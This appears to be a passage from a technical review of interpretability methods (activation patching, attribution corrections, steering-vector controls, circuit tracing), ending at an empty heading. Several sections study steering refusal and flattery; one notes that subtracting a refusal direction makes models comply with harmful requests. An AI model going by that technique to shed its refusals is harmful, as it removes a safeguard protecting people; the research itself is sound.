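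Three heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name in normal runs. The researchers who first mapped the circuit removed these three heads together and identified eight backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the removal and found that several of the eight do compensate. Removing head 2 in layer 10 normally lowers the logit difference by 0.05, but by 0.31 once the copying heads are gone. Head 2 in layer 11 normally lowers the logit difference by 0.36, but raises it by 0.24 once the copying heads are gone.

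Three other "backup" heads had almost the same effect whether or not the copying heads were present, so they seem to work alongside those heads rather than as spares. Their interaction with the network as a whole was negative, which might have suggested redundancy, so only removing the copying heads as a group could test whether they were spares.

Compensation and opposition can also distort step 5 of the test. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit with their A activations lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The gap comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. These heads help when the circuit is intact, and replacing them alone lowered the difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been replaced, they favour the wrong name, so replacing them as well raised the difference by about 1.08.

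The circuit accounts for 129 per cent of the effect of replacing all the heads, and everything else accounts for 39 per cent. Both figures are correct, and they show that when a circuit accounts for 90 per cent of an effect, the other components don't necessarily account for 10. A researcher should report the effects of removing the top k, removing everything else, and removing both.

### Estimating patches from gradients

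Exact patching needs a new run for every unit, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. An attribution score estimates the effect of each patch from its gradient:

attribution score = g · (u(B) − u(A))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the unit's activations under the two prompts, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation under A. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every unit. The method is exact if the output is a linear function of the unit's activation.

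Suppose instead that the output is the square of a unit's activation, which rises from 1 under A to 3 under B. The true effect of the patch is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient under A is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. The gradient under B is 6, which would give a score of 6 × 2 = 12. If the output is flat near A and rises sharply on the way to B, the gradient under A can be almost zero even though the effect is large.

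Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between u(A) and u(B). In the example the average gradient is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8, which is exact. However, this takes a lot of compute because each unit needs its own series of backward passes. Moving all the units at once takes fewer passes, but each unit's gradient is then computed with the rest of the network changed too, so the result no longer estimates the effect of patching that unit alone.

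### Correcting for curvature

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched unit. They add a second-order term to the estimate:

corrected score = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = u(B) − u(A), and H is the Hessian, which records how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the squaring example H is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the corrected score is 8. Computing H in full would be very expensive, but the formula only needs its product with δ, which takes one extra backward pass.

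Earlier corrections wrongly used the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function instead of the curvature of the whole network. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's curvature gave errors above 750 per cent.

The size of the correction also serves as a warning:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

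A score near 0 suggests the straight-line estimate can be trusted, while a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. For Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the units and caught 89 per cent of those with a relative error above 50 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the flagged units had such an error, but a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary correction or patch. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by exact patching and 27th by attribution. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

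The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five heads or other components with the largest true effects. The correction can also take several smaller steps between u(A) and u(B).

| Model and task | Attribution | One correction step | Five correction steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
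| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |

One step made the estimate worse for Pythia-410M because the activations under A and B were too far apart for a second-order estimate, and five steps fixed this. In Zhang and Wang's main table, one step cuts the error by a median of about 26 per cent across 14 combinations of model and task, and only one cut exceeds 62 per cent. They write that one step cuts the error on attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent, which is more than the table supports.

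On the factual questions, the error for Gemma-2-2B barely changed when the number of correction steps rose from one to five, although in theory this should reduce the upper limit on the remaining error 25-fold. Integrated gradients should also approach the exact answer as the number of steps grows, but its error stopped falling at the same level. The cause is unclear. It may be something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between what the estimates and the exact patches measure.

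Correction clearly takes less computation than integrated gradients when it uses one step or is applied only to flagged units. On GPT-2, selective correction achieved 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. By Zhang and Wang's count, however, five correction steps need the same ten backward passes per head as ten steps of integrated gradients, a method they call infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more because they estimate it would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

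### Two robot models with very different errors

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution scores with exact patches in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They edited the instruction by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, naming objects that weren't in the scene, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting it entirely. They measured the error in the predicted movement against a recorded demonstration.

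In GR00T N1.7, attribution scores had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were similar, at 0.972 and 0.097, so in π0.5 the scores did not rank the effects even roughly.

The worst errors came from edits that reversed directions. In four layers of π0.5, attribution predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching found effects between about −0.05 and −0.35, so the predictions were far too small and had the wrong sign. Leaving out these edits raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation.

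Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up between the patched layer and the output, which would make early layers the hardest to estimate. Their results only partly support this. The errors were often largest in early layers, but for edits other than reversed directions, the scores tracked exact patching reasonably well in early layers and underestimated it more in later ones. The two models differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this study which difference causes the problem.

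The team also used attribution to choose which layers to patch exactly, so they might never have patched a layer that attribution wrongly scored near zero. It would be safer to also patch a random sample of units and compare the results with the attribution scores before relying on those scores.

In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the prompt, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest attribution effects but hardly changed the activations' similarity score. The score, centred kernel alignment, subtracts the average activation and then compares how the inputs' activations are arranged relative to one another. It therefore does not detect an offset that is the same for every input, which may be most of the difference between "left" and "right".

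### Two cases of concentrated effect

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* looks for the components that determine whether a model chooses a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. It treats all the attention heads in a layer as one unit. In patching experiments on 71 pairs of prompts in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, four units stood out: the attention in layers 24 and 21, and the MLP blocks in layers 35 and 31.

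Integrated gradients on a different set of prompts peaked in the same places, with one peak at layer 24 and a second from layer 31 to layer 35. This agreement is useful because the two methods and sets of prompts are unlikely to share errors.

The result is evidence that the effect is concentrated, but weaker evidence that it is specific to temporal preference. The attention in layer 24 also had a large effect on a related task, in which the model classified time horizons as short or long. A probe could also predict an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning so far, from layers 19 to 31 with about 95 per cent accuracy. Those layers therefore aren't reserved for temporal preference, although the probe doesn't show that they use the reliability information. The ranking also doesn't measure how much of the effect the four units produce together, which would take a recovery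 curve with random sets of units.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) report a simpler case in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained 45 models, each with 4,051 parameters and two single-head attention layers, to predict symbols that depended on a shared hidden cause. In every model, one layer's attention was sparse, concentrated on a few positions, and the other's was diffuse. "Sparse" and "diffuse" here describe where the heads attend, not how many coordinates change when the prompt changes.

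The team patched each layer at the last token and measured recovery over the logits of the whole vocabulary:

recovery = (patched − A) · (B − A) / ‖B − A‖²

Each term is now a list of logits. The formula gives the share of the full change from A to B that the patch reproduces. When comparing a single number, it reduces to the earlier formula. It ignores any change at right angles to the difference between A and B, so a patch with large side effects could still score 1.

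Patching the sparse layer recovered a large share of the change, and patching the diffuse layer recovered almost none. Patching both recovered no more than patching the sparse layer alone, so this two-unit recovery curve is flat after the sparse layer. The sparse layer was the first layer in 31 models and the second in 14, so its role didn't depend on its depth.

But the sparse layer carried only part of the effect. Patching only the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past the attention layer, recovered 0.469 of it. The two prompts differed in their last token, so part of the difference was already in that token's embedding and could reach the output without attention. A search limited to attention layers would have found the right layer but missed nearly half of the effect. It's important to include the skip connection, or at least to report how much of the effect the chosen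 units don't recover.

### Ratios with a small denominator

Recovery divides by the gap between A and B, so it becomes unstable when the two prompts produce nearly the same output. If the gap is 0.02 and random variation moves the patched output by 0.01, recovery changes by 0.5 even if the patch does nothing.

This affects comparisons between rows in the Pythia-410M results. The single head with a recovery of 0.974 had the smallest gap, 0.239, so an error of 0.05 in the logit difference would change its score by 0.21. The same error would change the score for randomly ordered symbols by less than 0.02.

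Li and colleagues dealt with this by setting a minimum gap. In a scan of 1,024 conditions, they calculated ratios only for the 960 with a gap of at least 0.01 and recorded the rest as unusable. When a ratio compared two sets of heads, they also required the set in the denominator to beat random heads by more than 0.05. A minimum of 0.01 is still very low, so the raw change in logits should appear beside every ratio. Averaging the changes and gaps over all the prompts before dividing also helps, because it keeps a single pair with a tiny gap from dominating the average.

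### Behaviour spread over a long answer

The logit of a single token is an adequate measure when the answer is a name such as "John" or "Mary", but refusal, flattery and verse can affect an entire answer. A patch might change the first word without changing the style of the rest, or it might keep the first word and slightly shift every later one.

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) score whole answers instead. They ask a model to explain something in prose under prompt A and in verse under prompt B, and save both answers. They then run prompt A with one attention head patched from B and calculate:

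score = log p(B's answer) − log p(A's answer)

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If a patch raises the log probability of each of 200 tokens by 0.01, the total rises by 2, while measuring a single token would show a change of only 0.01. The effect of a patch is the answer's log probability in the patched run minus its log probability in the unpatched run. The unpatched value is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.

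The team used 50 prompt pairs for each of three behaviours (refusal, sycophancy and verse) and tested the rankings by steering the chosen heads. On refusal in Qwen-14B, with a standard steering method, steering heads chosen by patching succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average, compared with 41 per cent for heads chosen by attribution, 20 per cent for those chosen by probes and 25 per cent for random heads.

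Patching didn't always perform best. With a different steering method, heads chosen by probes produced verse 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for heads chosen by patching. Probes also did better on refusal in OLMo-13B with two of the three steering methods. These figures average over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, including runs that steered every head, where the ranking makes no difference. They may therefore understate how much the choice of heads matters when only a few are steered. Successful steering also leaves open whether a random push of the same size would have worked as well.

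Scoring a saved answer can also mislead, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. After a few lines of verse, the model will probably assign a high probability to more verse with or without the patch, so much of the score may come from the opening words. A patch that makes the model write a different poem also scores low, because the saved poem remains unlikely. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues let the steered models write freely and had another model judge the results. The same check is worth running on the top k heads after patching, since judging a few sets of heads takes much less work than judging every head separately.

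## Does the direction found do more than any push of the same size?

When researchers add an averaged difference vector to a new run and the behaviour changes, they often name the vector after the property that separated the prompts, such as "refusal" or "honesty". The change alone doesn't justify the name, because a large enough push in any direction alters what a model writes. If a model usually agrees with its user, for example, scrambling its activations may make it agree less often, which can be mistaken for the intended effect. Even if a vector has a larger effect than every random push, that effect may come from something else that all the prompt pairs shared, such as the letter of the answer.

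### Three kinds of random vector

The weakest control is an isotropic random vector, which is equally likely to point in any direction. The researcher draws each coordinate from a bell curve and scales the vector to the length of the steering vector. In 5,000 dimensions, the cosine between the two vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√5,000, or about 0.014, so they are almost perpendicular. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but an isotropic vector is drawn without accounting for this.

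A stricter control has the same covariance as real activations, so it tends to point where they vary most:

r = (ε₁h₁ + ε₂h₂ + … + εₙhₙ) / √(n − 1)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations from n prompts, with their average subtracted, and each ε is a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

The strictest of the three is the random-difference vector, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, build like a steering vector but from unrelated prompts:

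random difference = [(a(s₁) − a(s₁′)) + … + (a(s_P) − a(s_P′))] / P

The control direction is the average of P = 30 differences between a(s) and a(s′), rescaled to length 1, where a(s) is the activation for prompt s and s′ is another prompt chosen at random. This keeps the layer, the token position, the subtraction, the averaging and the covariance of the activations the same, but removes the concept that separates the two prompts in every real pair.

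Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim slightly overstate the match when they describe the control as matched in everything except meaning. Their random pairs are five-token snippets of web text, while their real pairs are sentences written by a language model, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The third control is only a little stricter than the second, because an average of 30 unrelated differences behaves much like a random draw from a normal distribution with the same covariance. Averaging the differences from an unrelated edit, such as an instruction to rhyme, would be stricter, because those pairs would also share a change.

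### Activation plateaus

The exponent test builds on two findings from 2024. Mack and Turner used a method called MELBO to search, without labelled prompts, for the vectors that changed later activations most. Some of these vectors steered the model in interpretable ways. A few months later, Heimersheim and Mendel described activation plateaus in GPT-2, where a small perturbation of the residual stream has almost no effect on later layers. How large the perturbation can be before later layers change much depends on its direction.

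Sensitivity alone is weak evidence that a direction is special, since some direction has to be the most sensitive. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore ask whether a model responds more to each of two directions than to mixtures of them. They perturbed the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Adding a vector would change the activation's length as well as its direction, so they rotated the activation instead:

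a(α) = cos α × a + sin α × ‖a‖ × d

Here a is the original activation, α is the angle of rotation, and d is the part of the candidate direction perpendicular to a, rescaled to length 1. The length of a(α) is ‖a‖ at every angle. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which the later activation moves further than a threshold. The threshold is half the largest movement that the less responsive of the two directions can produce. Each movement is a median over 30 snippets of web text.

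### The exponent test

The next step is to find the plateau-breaking angle for a range of mixtures, say from mostly "wealth" to mostly "gender". Let x be the amount of push along the first direction when the plateau breaks, divided by the amount that direction needs on its own, and let y be the same for the second direction. (The amount of push is proportional to the sine of the angle.) The exponent p is the value that best fits:

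xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the points lie on a circle, and an equal mixture needs the same push as a pure direction to break the plateau. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards and mixtures need more push. An equal mixture then needs 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/p) times as much push as a pure direction, a ratio that approaches 1.41 as p grows. At p = 2.3 the ratio is about 1.05, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to an equal mixture, which needs about 5 per cent more push.

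| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (averaged differences for one concept) | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |

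The contrastive row covers 318 pairs of directions, drawn from 14 concepts (such as gender and honesty), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Its interval lies clearly above that of the random-difference vectors, which are the strictest control, so this comparison supports the main result. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval overlaps the random-difference interval.

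Two further checks support the result for contrastive directions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across five other models and various layers, thresholds and text sources.

The test is motivated by the theory of superposition, which holds that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The features can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another, and a network that computes with them needs to dampen the interference while preserving the features. If p were 2, the network could favour at most as many directions as it has dimensions, which would be too few. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to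 them. The real models' features may therefore have higher exponents than the contrastive directions that approximate them. The paper also allows for other explanations, such as a mechanism that returns slightly perturbed activations to the region where activations normally lie.

The test provides no evidence about circuits because it measures the total movement at a late layer, which could come from three attention heads or three hundred. It also can't confirm that a direction is labelled correctly, since a direction for the answer letter "C" might be just as privileged as one for honesty. Preliminary experiments suggest that an exponent p above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature, as a search for directions with high exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

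### Matching the disruption instead of the length

Two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, and how far apart the activations were didn't predict how well 50 behaviours could be steered. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore adjust each vector's strength until all the vectors change next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They never use the behaviour under study to set the strength.

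Luo and colleagues' main audit concerns an averaged difference vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from flattering its user. At layer 28, the vector raised the logit of the intended answer, relative to the alternative, by an average of 4.23. They compared this effect with the effects of 320 vectors from each of three control families. The first family consisted of isotropic vectors, and the second of random combinations of the eight main directions of activation variance. For the third, they randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference vector before averaging, as in a permutation test.

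The p-values in the table allow for the three comparisons, and the audit required a value below 0.01.

| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors that beat the real one | p | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

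The steering vector passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third. But sign-flipped vectors can be poor stand-ins for an unrelated direction. If all the pairs had the same difference vector, any sign-flipped average that didn't cancel completely would, after rescaling, be either the original vector or its exact opposite. The more closely the pairs agree, the more closely the controls line up with the steering vector. All four controls that beat the steering vector had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it.

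The failed comparison is therefore weak evidence against the steering vector. Luo and colleagues still count the result as negative, because they set the rule in advance and the overlap doesn't by itself invalidate the p-value. They recommend reporting the cosines between the controls and the real vector, which requires no extra model runs.

The steering effect also depended only loosely on the exact direction. Control vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85 per cent. Beating an isotropic control therefore doesn't identify one particular direction, because a wide range of directions would beat it too. These averages pool the three control families, which differ in more than their cosines, and they come from one behaviour, layer and model.

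Random isotropic vectors had, on average, 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect. If steering acted linearly, they would raise the score as often as they lowered it, and their average effect would be close to zero. Some of the apparent reduction in flattery must therefore come from disruption that a push in almost any direction would cause. This doesn't mean that disruption accounts for a quarter of the real vector's effect. If it did, and simply added to the rest, reversing the vector would reverse only the rest, and the score would change by about −3.1 + 1.1 = −2.0. The measured change was −3.9, so the real vector's effect depends almost entirely on its sign.

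The vector failed the audit's second requirement against all three families. This requirement was based on the prompts where steering worked worst, using the seventh-smallest effect among 128 prompts. That effect was −1.5, so the vector pushed the answer the wrong way on at least seven prompts. The test can be passed, since a vector for switching from English to French met both requirements in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, neither pass held up under a check that allowed for a small departure from the assumptions of the randomisation.

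### Correcting the user or contradicting them

A simpler check is to reverse the situation the vector is meant to address. A model that puts truth before flattery should disagree with a user who is wrong and agree with one who is right. Luo and colleagues tested this on 64 facts, with one prompt where the user was wrong and another where the user was right, using two models and two scoring methods. Steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations of model and method when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. A general tendency to contradict the user would produce this pattern. Comparing the vector with random ones could not have revealed the problem, because contradicting the user is a real and consistent effect of the vector.

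The exception was Qwen3-14B when it was scored on its choice between complete answers. But when people rated freely written answers, steering made almost no difference to Qwen3-14B. It clearly helped DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct users who were wrong, without clear harm when users were right. The conclusion about each model therefore depends on how its answers are scored.

### Steering a letter instead of a meaning

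Many steering vectors come from multiple-choice questions in which each meaning has its own letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". A vector that moves the model from "taboo" to "expected" might therefore carry the meaning "expected" or just the letter "C". To find out which, they kept each vector and its strength fixed and changed what the letters meant.

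The table shows averages over four models and three vectors: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. Each value is the change in log likelihood after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
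| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo (reversed) | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The shift towards the letter was large in every row, but the shift towards the meaning was close to zero or negative in several. In the original arrangement the two shifts are identical, so anyone testing only that arrangement would have taken the whole 4.63 as evidence of steering by meaning, even after subtracting the random controls.

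Gao and colleagues also give standardised effects, which divide the average shift by its standard deviation across the question pairs. The effect on meaning was 4.94 with the original letters and about 0 with the reversed ones. The vectors may still have been working after the reversal, because the average would also be zero if each vector simply raised one letter and lowered another by the same amount. The taboo-to-expected vector would raise C and lower A, so after the reversal it would push fully towards "taboo". The taboo-to-normal vector would raise B and lower A. "Taboo" is now C, which wouldn't move, so half of the intended shift would remain. The same is true of the normal-to-expected vector, and the average is (−1 + ½ + ½) / 3 = 0. On this account, eight of the 12 combinations of model and vector should have stayed positive, and between six and eight did, depending on the random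 vectors subtracted.

But letters can't be the whole explanation. The standardised effect was 5.49 when the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", and 4.71 when they used made-up codewords. The vectors therefore carried some information about meaning, though letters tended to override it when the prompt offered them. The vectors' effect may still have been weaker than it was with letters, because a standardised effect can be high when a small shift is very consistent.

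Most of the letter effect came from a small part of the steering vector. From the gradients of the letters' logits, Gao and colleagues found between 4 and 16 directions per model that most strongly affect the choice of letter. The part of the steering vector along these directions had 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. The rest of the vector kept 1 per cent. Random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, confined to the same directions, changed the answer probabilities almost as much overall but had only about a twentieth of the letter effect. The push therefore had to favour the right letter rather than just disrupt the choice of letter.

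Whether the models followed the letter or the meaning more varied by model and task. With additional changes to the letters and order of the options, Llama, Mistral and Gemma still followed the letter more, but Qwen followed the meaning more. On a different set of moral judgements, the four models on average followed the meaning more under all five rearrangements.

A practical remedy is to average the vectors built from all six assignments of letters to meanings. This reduced the preference for letters in every model. It also cut the apparent success with the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised the effect on answers in words from 2.85 to 3.91. Free text is still worth checking separately, because effects on multiple-choice answers may not carry over to it. When Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models, the refusal vector strongly affected multiple-choice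 answers but didn't increase refusals in free text, while the sycophancy vector did the opposite.

### How optimisation can inflate an effect

An averaged difference vector depends only on the activations. Other methods search for the direction that changes the output most, so the direction they find can have effects that the difference between two prompts doesn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) analyses this for distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to copy from one run into another.

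Let d be the difference vector between two runs, g the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, and u a learned direction of length 1. If the network is roughly linear over the change, then:

effect of copying the whole activation = g · d

effect of copying only the part along u = (g · u) × (u · d)

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The prompts differ only in the first, so d = (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second, so g = (0, 1). Copying the whole activation from one prompt to the other doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate is the same under both prompts. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5), which changes the second coordinate and therefore the output by 0.5. Copying the perpendicular part as well would move the second coordinate back by 0.5 and remove the effect.

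When the effects of the perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. The largest possible excess depends on the angle θ between d and g:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole activation = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.2 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on prompts about film reviews, a direction trained to make the new answer as likely as possible moved the output 3 times as far as the full prompt change did. Across six small models, this factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

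Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training objective. They trained the direction to reproduce the effect of the full prompt change rather than exceed it, and across 14 models the direction's effect fell close to the effect of the full prompt change. With the usual objective, they also found learned directions that had an effect at places in the network where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

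The remedy is to copy the whole activation at the same place and report that effect next to the learned direction's effect. Copying involves no training, so if the learned direction has a larger effect, the excess probably comes from the search. The copied activation's effect isn't a strict upper limit on what the network can do, because copying whole activations at only a few token positions can produce more than the full effect. In Pythia-410M, copying at two positions produced about 120 per cent of it.

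### Which components carry an added direction

None of these controls shows which components an added direction acts through. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) trace those components for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it at one layer makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

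They then treated the unsteered run as A and the steered run as B, and used integrated gradients to score every connection between components from the steering layer onwards. About 8 to 11 per cent of the connections recovered 85 per cent of the steering effect, measured wherever the two runs had different most likely next tokens. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing, and random sets twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent. The effect is concentrated, but the chosen set in Qwen 3 8B still had 16,100 connections, which is a lot to interpret.

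An attention head's scores determine which tokens it takes information from, and its values determine what information it passes on. Cheng and colleagues blocked each of these routes separately and measured the average drop in steering performance.

| Blocked route | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.8% |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0% |
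| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP blocks | 45.2% |

The added vector therefore acts mainly by changing what the heads pass on and what the MLP blocks receive, and hardly at all by changing where the heads attend. This may be partly because steering adds the same vector at every token. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same if every token's score rises by the same amount. A prompt edit changes different tokens in different ways, so it could act through attention scores much more than this kind of steering does.

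Steering also needed only a small part of the vector. Most of the effect remained when gradients were used to choose which coordinates to keep and the other 85 to 96 per cent, depending on the model, were set to zero. But removing about 40 per cent at random also weakened the effect only slightly, so many coordinates seem to carry overlapping information.

Two refusal vectors trained by other methods had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other and with the averaged vector. Yet the three vectors' circuits shared roughly 90 per cent of their connections, and each circuit worked almost as well with the other vectors as with its own. All three vectors may act through a pathway for refusal, or the shared connections may be the ones that matter for any vector added at that layer. The study covers only refusal, so deciding between these explanations would require tracing a random vector and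 a vector for another behaviour from the same layer.

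## Does a different prompt use a different circuit?

Whether two prompts ask for the same thing does not reliably predict whether the model uses the same circuit to answer them. Rewording a prompt without changing what it asks for can replace most of the circuit's connections, and circuits for unrelated tasks can consist largely of the same components.

### Three ways for a circuit to change

An edit to a prompt can add components to the circuit. It can also keep the same components but change the signal between them, meaning the part of one component's output that a later component responds to. Or it can change only the strength of that signal.

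If copying a head's output from prompt B into prompt A shifts the model's answer, the head may have been inactive under A, carried different information, or carried the same information more weakly. Ordinary patching doesn't distinguish these cases, because recovery could be 0.4 in all three.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduce a tracing method called ACC++ that identifies both the components and the signals behind the answer to a single prompt. It starts from the score that an attention head gives to a pair of tokens, which determines how much the later token (the destination) takes from the earlier one (the source). This score can be written as a sum:

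score = Σₖ (x(d) · uₖ) × σₖ × (vₖ · x(s))

Here x(d) and x(s) are the residual streams at the destination and the source. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from a singular value decomposition of the head's weights. In each channel k, the head multiplies the projection of x(d) onto uₖ by the projection of x(s) onto vₖ. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the score splits further into contributions, each from one earlier component through one channel.

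The tracing then has four steps:

1. Find the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer.
2. For each attention head among them, take the token pair it attends to and list every contribution to that attention.
3. Rank the contributions by integrated gradients and remove them from the top until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals.
4. Repeat the search for the heads that sent those signals, and continue back through the network until no attention remains to be explained.

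The method calculates the removals from stored activations, so it needs only one run of the model and no second prompt. On prompts like the one about Mary, John and the milk, the average circuit in GPT-2 small had 85 nodes and 154 signals. Most signals used a single channel.

The method explains where heads attend, but not what they pass on from there. It also stops tracing a signal at the MLP block that produced it, so it doesn't show what led the block to produce that signal. These omissions would be serious for some changes. For example, the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues traced worked mainly through attention values and MLP blocks.

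### One head with opposed inputs

Franco and colleagues traced name prompts in two orders and 15 wordings. In one order the answer is the first name mentioned, and in the other it is the second. Prompts A and B in the milk example differ in exactly this way. To compare two circuits, the team listed the signals in each and calculated their overlap, known as the Jaccard index:

overlap = (number of units in both sets) / (number of units in either set)

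In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and wording made little further difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups, divided by wording. The same prompt edit can therefore change which circuit one model uses but have little effect on the circuit in another.

The most interesting difference in GPT-2 small is in the input to head 9 in layer 9, the name-copying head from the patching experiments. The head copies the correct name under both orders, but the combined signals that reach it at the final token point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative).

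When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark that name with a feature automatically described as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching feature at the final token, and head 9 attends to the name where the two features match. This can't work when the answer is the first name, and the circuit then relies on looser cues about parallel or repeated structure. The two orders therefore differ in both of the first two ways, because different heads supply the decisive information and a shared head receives a different signal.

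A head can do the same thing even when its inputs are opposed. Each channel in the score formula multiplies a destination term by a source term, so if both terms change sign, the product stays the same. The head can keep copying the right name as long as the features on the names change sign along with the signal at the final token.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the directions. A language model wrote each description from examples, and another judged whether it fitted. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent of the signals had a description that fitted relevant text better than random text, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

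Similarly, in mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese reused many of the same components. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language, which suggests that the shared components carry partly language-specific signals. Circuit similarity also correlated with how similar the languages were in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88). But these correlations are weak evidence because four languages make only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them.

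### When only the strength changes

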